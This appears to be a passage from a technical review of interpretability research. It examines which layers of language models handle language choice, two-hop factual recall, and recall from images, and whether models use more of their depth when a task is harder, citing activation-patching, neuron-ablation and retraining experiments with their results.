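Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, tested this layout in two 32-layer chat models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. By a neuron they mean one row or column of any weight matrix, in attention or in an MLP. They scored a neuron $N$ in layer $i$ by how far the layer's output on a document $c$ moves when the neuron's weights are zero:

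$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \big\lVert h_{i+1}^{\text{without } N}(c) - h_{i+1}(c) \big\rVert_2$$

A neuron is assigned to a language if its score passes a threshold on every document in a sample of that language. These neurons make up about 0.13% of the total. Switching them off in Vicuna lowered its average summarization score across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.4, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. Random neurons are a weak control, because most neurons matter little in any language. The definition also allows a "Chinese" neuron to be important for English too.

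Zhao and colleagues then divided the layers into blocks for understanding, task-solving and generation, and switched off one language's neurons in one block at a time. The table gives accuracy on XQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, in English and averaged over German, Chinese and Spanish.

| Block switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
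| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Understanding (up to 0.25 in Vicuna, 0.19 in Mistral) | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Task-solving | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Generation (from 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.94 in Mistral) | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

The early block fits the layout well, since English barely changes and the other languages lose seven or eight points. Its size is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries based on how much Chinese scores fell on this same test. In Vicuna, switching off Chinese neurons in the first six layers lowered the Chinese score by 0.4 points. Including layers seven and eight increased the drop to 10.6 points.

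In the middle block, Vicuna lost about as much accuracy in English as in the other languages, even though the neurons were identified from German, Chinese or Spanish text. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model solves tasks in English. But the loss shows only that several languages depend on these neurons, which could also happen if the model used no particular language in that block. Mistral's accuracy fell by 3.9 points in English and 8.7 points in other languages, so its middle block looks less shared across languages than Vicuna's.

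The evidence is weakest for the late block. Its neurons hardly matter for reading comprehension, as the layout predicts. The layout also predicts that they matter a great deal for writing summaries, but switching them off lowered summarization scores by only 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. Most of the collapse in the first experiment must therefore come from earlier layers, or from losing neurons in several blocks at once.

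Two other groups, using criteria that compare languages directly, also found language-specific neurons concentrated at both ends of the network. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for neurons that fire for only one of six languages. Most were in the first and last few layers, and the sets for different languages overlapped by less than 5%. Altering under 1% of a model's neurons drastically changed how likely it was to write in a given language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, also found them mostly in the first and last layers, and could steer the output language by switching them on or off.

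### Moving a concept without its language

Switching off neurons shows which blocks a language depends on, but not when the choice of language and the meaning of a word reach the last token position. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) measured when each arrives in Llama-2-7B by patching between pairs of translation prompts. For example, one prompt asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, across 200 such pairs.

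| Layers patched | Relative depth | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.03–0.38 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | 0.41–0.53 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | 0.56–1.00 | "book" in Italian |

At layer 12, the last position holds the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept, so the patched model retrieves "lemon" from its own prompt and outputs it in Italian. From about layer 16, the position also holds the concept, and the patch replaces both the language and the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that the concept seems to arrive over several layers, 16 to 20 (0.53–0.66).

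The patching result fits the idea that the half-depth boundary in the lens readings is a routing step. It also shows that the choice of Chinese is available at depth 0.41, long before Chinese words take the lead at 0.88. The late switch is therefore probably where the model applies a choice it has carried through half the network, and it can't be where the model first selects the language.

The answer "book" in Chinese, a new concept in the old language, does not appear in the table. Dumas and colleagues got this answer by patching a different token, the last one of the word to be translated, in a given layer and all later ones. This worked when the first patched layer was anywhere from 0 to 15. So an experimenter can change either the language or the concept without changing the other.

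That still leaves two possibilities. The model may represent a concept and its language separately, or it may hold a German "book" and an Italian "book" and learn a mapping for each pair of languages. To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and patched in the average. If each activation is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average keeps the concept intact:

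$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging a concept's activations across languages improved translation, both in this model and in five others, including Llama-2-70B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B. If concept and language were entangled, the average would mix five different words and translation should get worse. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages gave no improvement, so the gain comes from mixing languages and not just from reducing noise. With the averaged activations, the model could also write a definition of the concept about as well as it does from a direct prompt.

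Dumas and colleagues conclude that the representations don't depend on language. The experiment is good evidence against separate mappings for each pair of languages, but it doesn't rule out English as a pivot. If the model had already turned all five words into something close to the English "book" by the layers where the last position reads them, the average would also work well. The test words are also simple and mostly name things one can draw. They don't include words with no direct counterpart in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

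### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same work that traced the sum 36 + 59. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and mapped the features behind each answer. In all three maps, features for "small" and for opposites activate features for "large". Other features track the language of the prompt and make the answer in that language ("large", "grand" or 大) more likely.

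The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small". Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it answer "cold", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The operation, the word and the language can therefore be changed independently, at least in this sentence pattern. In a comparison of translated paragraphs, languages shared the most features in the middle of the network.

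Claude's training data isn't public, so this work can't show whether the shared core depends on how much English a model has read. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests that directly. Its researchers trained 12-layer models on five languages (English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese) with English making up between 90% and 20% of the text, and another model with no English at all. They trained a substitute for each model's MLPs and scored every feature $f$ by how evenly its activity spreads over the languages:

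$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's active sequences in language $l$. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores highest. In every 12-layer model, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. Without English, scores peaked at about 0.5–0.6 in layers 5 and 6. English is therefore not necessary for the middle layers to share features across languages, but it does pull the other languages towards itself. The overlap between their language features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the English share grew.

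The 4-layer models had no such peak, and all their layers scored about the same. The researchers suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. But the small models were also trained on a different dataset, of simple children's stories, so depth may not be the only reason. Either way, this limits how universal the layout can be, since all these models process the same five languages.

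Swapping one language's late features for another's raised the rank of words in the new language, but usually not enough to put the right word first. For that, the researchers had to change more features or try several intervention strengths. Part of the reason may be that the late features get their information from much earlier in the model, since the researchers could trace it back to early features and the token embeddings. The middle layers may therefore use shared features while the residual stream carries the language's identity past them, as the patching in Llama-2-7B also suggests.

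They also fine-tuned the models on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared features before and after. The features that changed most were in the last layer, and they consistently raised the probability of words in the fine-tuning language. This suggests that the late switch works by promoting the new word rather than suppressing the English one, although fine-tuning may strengthen a mechanism that the original model did not rely on.

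### Recalling a fact in another language

When a model answers a factual question in a language other than English, the stages of multilingual processing and the recall circuit have to fit into the same layers. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al., 2024) compared recall in ten languages with earlier findings on English-only models.

As in the English account, information about the subject flows to the last position in the later layers, and an extraction phase follows. However, late MLPs join attention in extracting the answer, whereas attention did more of the extraction in GPT-2 XL. The last position receives the answer's language after the relation and before the extraction. When a French prompt asks for the official language of Germany, for example, the last position would first receive the relation ("official language of"), then the requirement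 that the answer be in French, and only then "allemand".

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model represents the subject and relation multilingually but that extraction is language-specific, since the language is already encoded when extraction begins. If this is right, the change from shared to language-specific processing happens inside the recall circuit, not in a separate stage after recall.

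Dumas and colleagues describe this order as the opposite of theirs, because in translation the language arrived before the concept. The two results conflict if the concept in a recall prompt is the relation. If it is instead the content that the model draws from the subject, the language arrives before the content in both tasks. The relation would then correspond to the instruction to translate, which the examples in a translation prompt give together with the language.

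Some variation remains under this reading. Patching by Qian and Scherrer showed that in Gemma-3-4B the content arrives before the choice of language, but in mT5 relation and language reach the last position at similar layers. mT5 is an encoder-decoder model, so its encoder processes the whole prompt before its decoder starts to write. Both pieces of information are probably ready by the time the decoder reads them, so the order of arrival probably depends partly on architecture.

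### Retraining a few layers

If the last layers control the language of the answer, retraining only those layers should correct a model that answers in the wrong language. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen-3-32B (64 layers) and BLOOM-7.1B (30 layers). Qwen often answers in English when the instructions are in English and the question is in another language, such as Hindi. In Qwen, the lens showed English as the leading language until about layer 55 (a relative depth of roughly 0.87), where the representations of the same prompt in different languages also began to diverge.

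The training questions came from the business subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the test questions from its other 52 subjects. The table shows Qwen's results with English instructions, averaged over languages.

| Layers retrained | Answers in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| A random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% |

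Retraining only the last two layers works almost as well as retraining them all. But retraining randomly selected layers also corrected the language on this test, so the first column alone doesn't show that the last layers control language. Unlike retraining the last two layers, retraining the random layers ruined the answers. It also failed to correct the language on maths problems written entirely in one language, where the share of answers in the right language stayed at about 66%, while retraining the last two layers raised it to 99%. Retraining two neighbouring layers in the middle would have been a more informative control.

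Tamo and colleagues also report that the middle layers were virtually identical before and after retraining, and they take this as evidence that the change stayed where they made it. But this was to be expected, since changing the last two layers can't alter what the layers below compute from the same text. More surprisingly, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 66.6% to 86.8%, which shouldn't have happened if the last two layers only chose the language. The training examples included worked reasoning, so the model may have learned to set out its answers better, but that would also mean the retraining changed more than language control.

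All of a model's output passes through its last layers, so retraining them could change many kinds of behaviour that the model normally determines in earlier layers. As with the fact-editing experiments of Hase and colleagues, successfully changing a behaviour at a given layer is weak evidence that the model normally produces it there.

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, retrained blocks from all parts of the network. They split Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen2-7B-Instruct (28 layers) into conceptualization, reasoning and textualization layers, and split the reasoning layers again into active and idle ones. The boundaries come from two measurements at the last position:

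1. They compared the residual stream for the same question in two languages. The first bend in this similarity curve marks the end of conceptualization. They find it where the second difference of the similarity $g^k$ at layer $k$ changes sign:

$$\Delta^2 g^k = g^{k+1} - 2g^k + g^{k-1}$$

2. They compared each layer's stream with the next layer's. Layers that change it very little (a similarity above 0.94) count as idle, and textualization starts when the similarity falls again.

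In Llama, this places conceptualization in layers 0 and 1 and textualization in layers 30 and 31 for all four tasks studied. Only the boundary between active and idle layers varies by task, from layer 20 to layer 22. The outer boundaries are less firm than this suggests. On one logic task, the similarity between the English and Chinese versions is 0.75 at layer 2, where reasoning supposedly begins, and keeps rising to 0.85 at layer 12. It then falls from 0.80 at layer 24 to 0.63 at layer 29, within the layers labelled idle. By this measure, the shift towards a particular language starts at a relative depth of about 0.8, not 0.97.

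The table shows accuracy after retraining each block, with the best block in each row in bold. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogicalDeduction are tests of logic, and GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems.

| Model and task | Untuned | Conceptualization | Active reasoning | Idle reasoning | Textualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ProofWriter | 45.7 | 37.3 | **57.7** | 48.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama, FOLIO | 55.4 | 53.4 | **58.2** | 56.7 | 55.5 |
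| Llama, LogicalDeduction | 46.3 | 45.7 | **53.6** | 46.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 50.0 | **74.0** | 67.9 | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, ProofWriter | 48.0 | 45.5 | **53.5** | none | 47.5 |
| Qwen, FOLIO | 34.3 | 27.1 | **44.7** | none | 28.6 |
| Qwen, LogicalDeduction | 50.3 | 48.1 | **57.1** | 49.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 78.9 | 75.3 | **75.8** | none | 72.3 |

The same division into stages applies to every task, but the stage where training helps most depends on the task, because a stage can be present in every task and limit performance in only some. Llama has to read every problem, reason about it and put the answer into words. Its mistakes on logic puzzles seem to arise mostly in the reasoning, while its mistakes on maths problems may come from how it first represents the text. A universal scheme could therefore be right about what each block does without predicting which block matters most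 for a given task.

The evidence for such variation rests on one row. Retraining the active reasoning layers gave the best result in seven of the eight cases, but that block has 18 to 23 layers, so it also had far more weights to adjust than the others. The exception is Llama on GSM8K, where retraining two layers beat retraining twenty. Retraining any of the blocks made Qwen worse on the same maths problems, and the results for its first and middle layers were within half a point of each other.

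A second test by Shao and colleagues is inconclusive. They stored one block's weights at low precision and measured how much accuracy fell, then kept that block precise and lowered the precision of the rest. On GSM8K, lowering the precision of Llama's active reasoning layers reduced accuracy the most, to 58.95%, compared with 60.30% for the conceptualization layers. Keeping the conceptualization layers precise gave the best score, 63.43%, but keeping the textualization layers precise gave 63.30%. These gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

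### Order, depth and function

The groups agree more closely on where the late block starts than on where the early block ends. The table gives both boundaries in relative depth.

| Model | Evidence | Early block ends | Late block starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Switching off neurons | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | Switching off neurons | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Similarity between languages and layers | 0.06 | 0.97 |
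| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Similarity between languages and layers | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Lens and similarity between languages | About 0.1 | About 0.88 |

The late boundaries all lie within 0.1 of the start of residual sharpening in the four-stage scheme, which is at a relative depth of about 0.9. The match is looser than it seems, because Llama's similarity curve already turns down at 0.8. The early boundaries range from 0.06 to 0.25. Detokenization ends at about 0.2, and Llama's early boundary is more than 0.1 away from that. Between the two boundaries, the layout has a single shared block, whereas the four-stage scheme changes from feature engineering to prediction ensembling. Patching in Llama-2-7B suggests that a change also occurs within the shared block, since the concept reaches the last position at 0.53, but this change is again a routing step.

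The early block's function best fits detokenization and feature engineering. In the transcoder study, for example, the tokenizer splits Arabic words into so many fragments that the first layers, up to layer 3 of 12, are taken up with reassembling them. The late block does not fit residual sharpening well, because the late language features mostly seem to add words of the required language.

The order of the three blocks is close to inevitable. The prompt and the answer are both words of some language, so anything the languages share can only come in between. But the last position could receive the language and the content in either order. Language comes first when Llama-2-7B translates, whereas content comes first in Gemma-3-4B. In recall, language follows the relation but precedes the extraction of the answer. These experiments differ in both model and task, so they can't show which is responsible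 for the different orders. Patching one model on translation and on recall, with the same words and the same pair of languages, would separate the effects of model and task.

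## Factual recall that starts late, in two-hop questions and images

The recall studies used prompts that name their subject, so the early MLPs can immediately begin adding facts at the subject's last token. Researchers can delay this by leaving the name out. A model completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" must work out that the performer is John Lennon before it can look up his wife. A model answering a question about a photograph must first recognise what the photograph shows.

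When the subject's identity becomes available only in late layers, lookup should fail if the facts are stored in the weights of particular earlier layers, and happen later if the model can look up facts at any depth. The result may also be mixed, because a model may store some facts at several depths and others at only one.

### Two facts in one question

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six models on questions of this kind, built from the public database Wikidata. They call Lennon the bridge entity. To exclude lucky guesses, they dropped any question that a model could still answer with part of the first fact missing ("The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could complete each half separately.

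To find where each entity appears, they used Patchscopes, which copies the residual stream at one token and layer into a placeholder in a second prompt. The second prompt contains short descriptions of entities ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation"), so the model continues by describing whatever the placeholder holds. Unlike the logit lens, this can detect an entity that isn't yet in the output layer's format. However, if the copied stream holds only "the performer of Imagine", the layers that decode it might compute "John Lennon" themselves, so Patchscopes may place the bridge entity at too early a layer.

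The table gives the mean relative depth at which each result first appeared, for correctly answered questions. The last column uses a stricter criterion, requiring an MLP output at the last position to favour the model's answer over every other word.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Answer at "is" | MLP output favours the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
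| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears first on average, followed by the answer at the last position. Between these two steps, at a mean depth of 0.34 to 0.43, Biran and colleagues detected information moving from "Imagine" to "is". The answer can be decoded long before an MLP favours it outright. Similarly, a probe could decode the sum in Llama-3-8B well before the lens could.

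The order is less clear at the last position. If the model looks up the spouse there, "John Lennon" should reach that position before "Yoko Ono" appears. But in three of the four Llama models, the bridge entity became decodable there later than the answer, on average at layer 35.2 versus 30.7 in Llama 3 70B. These averages cover different sets of questions, since Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last position in only 34–75% of the correct cases. Still, some answers may not depend on a lookup at the last position. The layers that add facts about Lennon at "Imagine" may also add his wife, and later attention could then extract her name as in ordinary recall.

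Other evidence does point to a second lookup at the last position. In all six models, MLP outputs there favoured the final answer more often than attention outputs did, whereas attention contributed more when GPT-2 XL recalled a single fact. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that intervening on MLP layers 17 to 21 at the last position affected the second answer, while the effect in a control group was negligible at every layer. These layers are deeper than the ones that supply most single-step facts.

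The same fact may therefore need to be stored in deeper layers too before a model can use it as the second step. Consistent with this, *ACE* (2025) reports that editing deeper MLP layers improves answers to multi-step questions, particularly when the prompt does not name the edited fact's subject. However, edits are only weak evidence of where recall happens.

### Back-patching

If the second lookup fails because it starts too late, returning the late result to the early layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

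1. Run the model on a question it fails and save the stream at one token after a late layer.
2. Run the same question again, and insert the saved stream at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run and check the answer.

They did this separately for "Imagine" and for "is". The table shows the share of failed questions that back-patching corrected.

| Model | Patch at "Imagine" | Patch at "is" |
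|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These rates are upper limits, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 such pairs. Suppose each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of hitting the right answer by accident. The share of questions corrected would then be:

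$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$$

Neighbouring pairs behave alike, so chance should contribute less, but the published rates include no estimate of its contribution. For the same reason, little follows from the finding that 100% of the correctly answered questions stayed correct, since only one pair has to preserve each answer.

The pattern among the successful layer pairs is better evidence. In Llama 2 13B, patches at "is" worked mostly when they moved a stream from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation requires. At "Imagine", patches worked mostly when the source layer was in the lower part of the network, where the model is still resolving the first fact. These patches seem to give the first lookup more layers to finish.

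Using one layer pair for all questions gives much smaller gains than choosing a pair for each question, at least on a different task. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) tested back-patching on ambiguous words in Gemma-2. Choosing the best pair for each question improved performance by more than 30%, but no single pair achieved this, and inserting late streams into the earliest layers regularly hurt performance. *Auto-Patching* (2025) replaces the search with a classifier that decides which hidden states to patch, and reports better two-hop results for LLaMA2 on the MuSiQue dataset. A fairer test of the original claim would choose the layer pair on half of the questions, apply it to the other half, and compare the result with that of patching in streams from unrelated questions.

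Biran and colleagues also argue that models resolve the bridge entity later on questions they get wrong. This is clearly true of Llama 3 8B, which resolves it at layer 11.9 on failed questions and layer 8.9 on correct ones. But Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B resolve it slightly earlier on failed questions, so late resolution can't fully explain the failures.

### Revisions from 2026

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, repeated the Patchscopes analysis with GPT-J and Llama3-8B on questions with up to four steps. On two-hop questions they found the same order as Biran and colleagues. With more steps, the final answer could become decodable at the last position in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity did at the subject. They propose that models do not always work through the chain, because the last few words of a question can call up plausible answers in shallow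 layers. Similarly, the relation heads of Chughtai and colleagues raise the scores of many cities whichever country the prompt names.

The early answers may partly be guesses. Liu and colleagues kept only questions where the model got the whole question and every single fact right, but this filter alone does not remove answers that are easy to guess from the last relation. They also tested whether the shallow signal matters by inserting corrupted activations into a clean run. Corrupting the last tokens had a larger effect than corrupting the subject in GPT-J, but a much smaller one in Llama3-8B, so the shortcut seems to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model. They explain back-patching as strengthening this shallow recall, so early layers still have an important role in their account.

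Their counts also show that late lookup often succeeds. Llama3-8B correctly answered 609 of the 1,029 two-hop questions for which it could recall both facts (59%), and GPT-J answered 233 of 531 (44%). Some of these successes may be shortcuts, but the figures are consistent with the models being able to retrieve many facts late, though not all.

Another way to test for a shortage of layers is to use a model that reuses them. Ouro, a looped language model, runs its text through the same stack of layers four times, so the early layers can use results from the end of the previous pass. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, gave two Ouro models eight facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", and asked for the colour in Bob's box. The models' accuracy rose from 58% and 65% after one pass to 94% and 99.5% after three. On single-step questions, accuracy was already above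 95% after one pass, so the extra passes mainly helped with combining facts.

Mu and Wang then copied the last position's attention queries (the vectors that determine what each head looks for) from the third pass into the first. This corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that only the third pass had answered correctly. Copying queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected by chance among four colours. Unlike back-patching, the procedure was the same for every question. On natural two-hop questions, however, it corrected about a third in the larger model, compared with roughly a fifth using another question's queries, and had almost no effect in the smaller model. These results support the idea that combining facts can need more layers, but they don't show where a model stores facts, because the prompt supplied them.

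### Recognising an entity from an image

Vision-language models delay the subject in a different way. Many of them use an adapter, a small trained module that converts an image encoder's output into vectors that an existing language model reads alongside the text tokens. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models' answers to factual questions about entities in images, such as the country where a pictured glacier lies, with their answers when the question named the entity in text. Each model answered 1,000 questions, and the researchers discarded images that it could not identify, so the comparison should measure recall more than recognition.

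The table gives accuracy for ten of the models. "Native" models were trained on images and text together from the start, and "cross-attention" models read the image through additional attention blocks. The last two columns give accuracy when the model was prompted to reason in words before answering.

| Model | Design | Text | Image | Text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
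| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
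| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with images, all except the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The two-point drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is within sampling error. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's very large amount of image training makes up for its adapter design.

They explain the drop as a two-hop problem. The early MLPs of the original language model learned to respond to names in text, but the adapter's vectors are quite different from word vectors. The model recognises the glacier only in later layers, after the MLPs that could have added "Argentina". Written reasoning should help because it puts the name into the text, so the early layers process it as an ordinary token. It narrowed the gap in most models, but not in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

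Attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of activation patching, identified the layers each model relied on. When the question named the entity in text, the language models relied on early layers at the entity's tokens and on middle-to-late layers at the last position. With images, the three LLaVA models tested relied only on the middle-to-late layers at the last position, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sets of layers. Consistent with this, linear probes could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but from every layer in the other two.

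Those probes use the residual stream averaged over the question's tokens, not the image tokens, so they show when the object's identity reaches the question. The image tokens might hold it earlier.

### Supplying the missing facts

For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the original language model answered correctly and the vision-language model did not. They ran the language model with the entity's name, saved its early MLP outputs at the name, and inserted them at image tokens in the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the failures on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching the image tokens corrected 13%.

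The 19-point gap over random positions is the useful figure, but it may still be too large. When the two models' next tokens differed, the method chose the position where the inserted outputs would most favour the language model's own answer, which was correct on all of these questions. Random patching did not use this information. The inserted outputs may also already contain "Argentina", so the experiment shows that the vision-language model can use the facts once it has them, but not that it lacked them because recognition came late.

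Back-patching should have been the more direct test, since it copies the representation of the recognised entity back to the early layers, where the fact can be looked up. Its poor result counts against the explanation, but the chosen layers may have been wrong. In the two smaller LLaVA models, the representation was taken from layers 6 to 16, possibly before recognition was complete. In the 13B model, it was inserted at layers 13 to 23, after most of the early MLPs.

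Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with recall in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They back-patched image tokens in Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, choosing the best layers for each model and task. On average this closed 32% of the gap between image and text, but factual recall improved by only 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that identifying an entity may need more processing at the question's tokens. If so, back-patching the image tokens targets the wrong part of the computation.

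Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, offer an account that fits this suggestion. In PaliGemma, which has 18 layers, they found that image tokens barely change with depth and that the last position attends to them mainly in the final layers. Replacing the image tokens' late residual streams with early ones hardly changed the output. This suggests that recognition happens when text tokens read the image, not gradually at the image tokens. But they did not test factual recall, and the replacement would also have little effect if the late layers made little use of the image tokens.

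### Fixed lookup and the stage schemes

The two-hop and image results suggest that lookup is concentrated in early layers but not confined to them. The models that avoid the image problem recognise the entity early enough for the usual layers to work on it. Training changed the depth of recognition but left the lookup in roughly the same layers.

In the four-stage scheme, the first lookup at "Imagine" fits feature engineering in both function and depth. The second lookup has the same function but happens at the last position, after a routing step. The answer becomes decodable there at a relative depth of 0.40 to 0.54, which is within the 0.1 margin of feature engineering, but the MLPs that favour it outright are in the range of prediction ensembling. The scheme can place each lookup, but it cannot represent that a question needs two.

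Even if a model stores facts at fixed depths, the layers there don't necessarily play the same role in other tasks. Llama-3-8B can compute a sum at 0.50 to 0.78 of its depth without combining the numbers in its early layers, although it often can't retrieve a second fact that late. Failed lookups therefore show where a model stores certain facts, but layers too late to retrieve one of them may still be able to do arithmetic.

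## Experiments that make one task harder

A two-hop question is a harder version of a one-hop question, and models often fail on it even when they know both facts it requires. Researchers have also varied difficulty over a wider range, using longer chains of reasoning or harder maths problems. If the computation a task requires determines the depth at which its steps occur, a harder version should use more layers or later ones. If each layer has a fixed function, the same layers should do the same work on easy and hard problems, and the model should fail more often on the hard ones.

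Making a task harder can add only a few layers to the computation. Suppose a story states a chain of ten family relations and asks how the first person is related to the last. A model that combines the relations one at a time needs nine steps. A model that merges neighbouring relations in parallel needs only $\lceil \log_2 10 \rceil = 4$ rounds, compared with one round for a chain of two. At one layer per round, the longer chain would take three extra layers, or 0.09 of the depth of a 32-layer model. A measurement has to be accurate to a few layers to detect that. It also has to find both where the computation starts and where it ends, because a model could use more layers by starting earlier as well as by finishing later.

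### What the second half of the layers contributes

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mostly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K. They first compared the size of what each layer adds with the size of the residual stream it adds to:

$$c_\ell = \frac{\lVert x_{\ell+1}-x_\ell\rVert}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert}$$

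This ratio stayed steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. We would expect a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop, because the stream grows as layers add to it, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) discourages later layers from growing to match.

The direction of the additions also changes at this point. Through most of the first half, layers tend to add vectors that oppose what the residual stream already contains, and in the second half they tend to strengthen it. Csordás and colleagues interpret the early opposition as erasing features. They caution that this measure would miss new features written by a layer that also strengthens old ones.

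Next, they skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how much this changed the contribution of each later layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_{s\to\ell}=\frac{\lVert (x_{\ell+1}-x_\ell)-(\bar x_{\ell+1}-\bar x_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert x_{\ell+1}-x_\ell\rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the contributions of later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the late layers mattered about as much for the output as the early ones. A variant of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effects only on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top.

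The position of the change fits the arithmetic results. In LLaMA3-70B, the operands of a sum reach the last token position at layer 39 of 80, so attention probably has less information to move after that. The position also fits the four-stage scheme, in which prediction ensembling starts at half depth.

Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that the second half of the layers only refines the prediction for the current token seems too strong, because these measurements would look similar if those layers also did calculations. In Llama-3-8B, MLPs build a sum at the last position between about 0.5 and 0.8 of the depth, and the circuits for different digits work in parallel, so they depend little on one another. The answer then becomes the next token in the text, and later positions can read it from there without using those layers' outputs.

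### A depth score that stays flat

To test difficulty directly, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's importance $e_\ell$:

$$d=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

A layer's importance here means the effect that skipping it has on later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, with importances 0.6 and 0.2, the score would be 15. If layer 30's importance rose to 0.6, the score would be 20.

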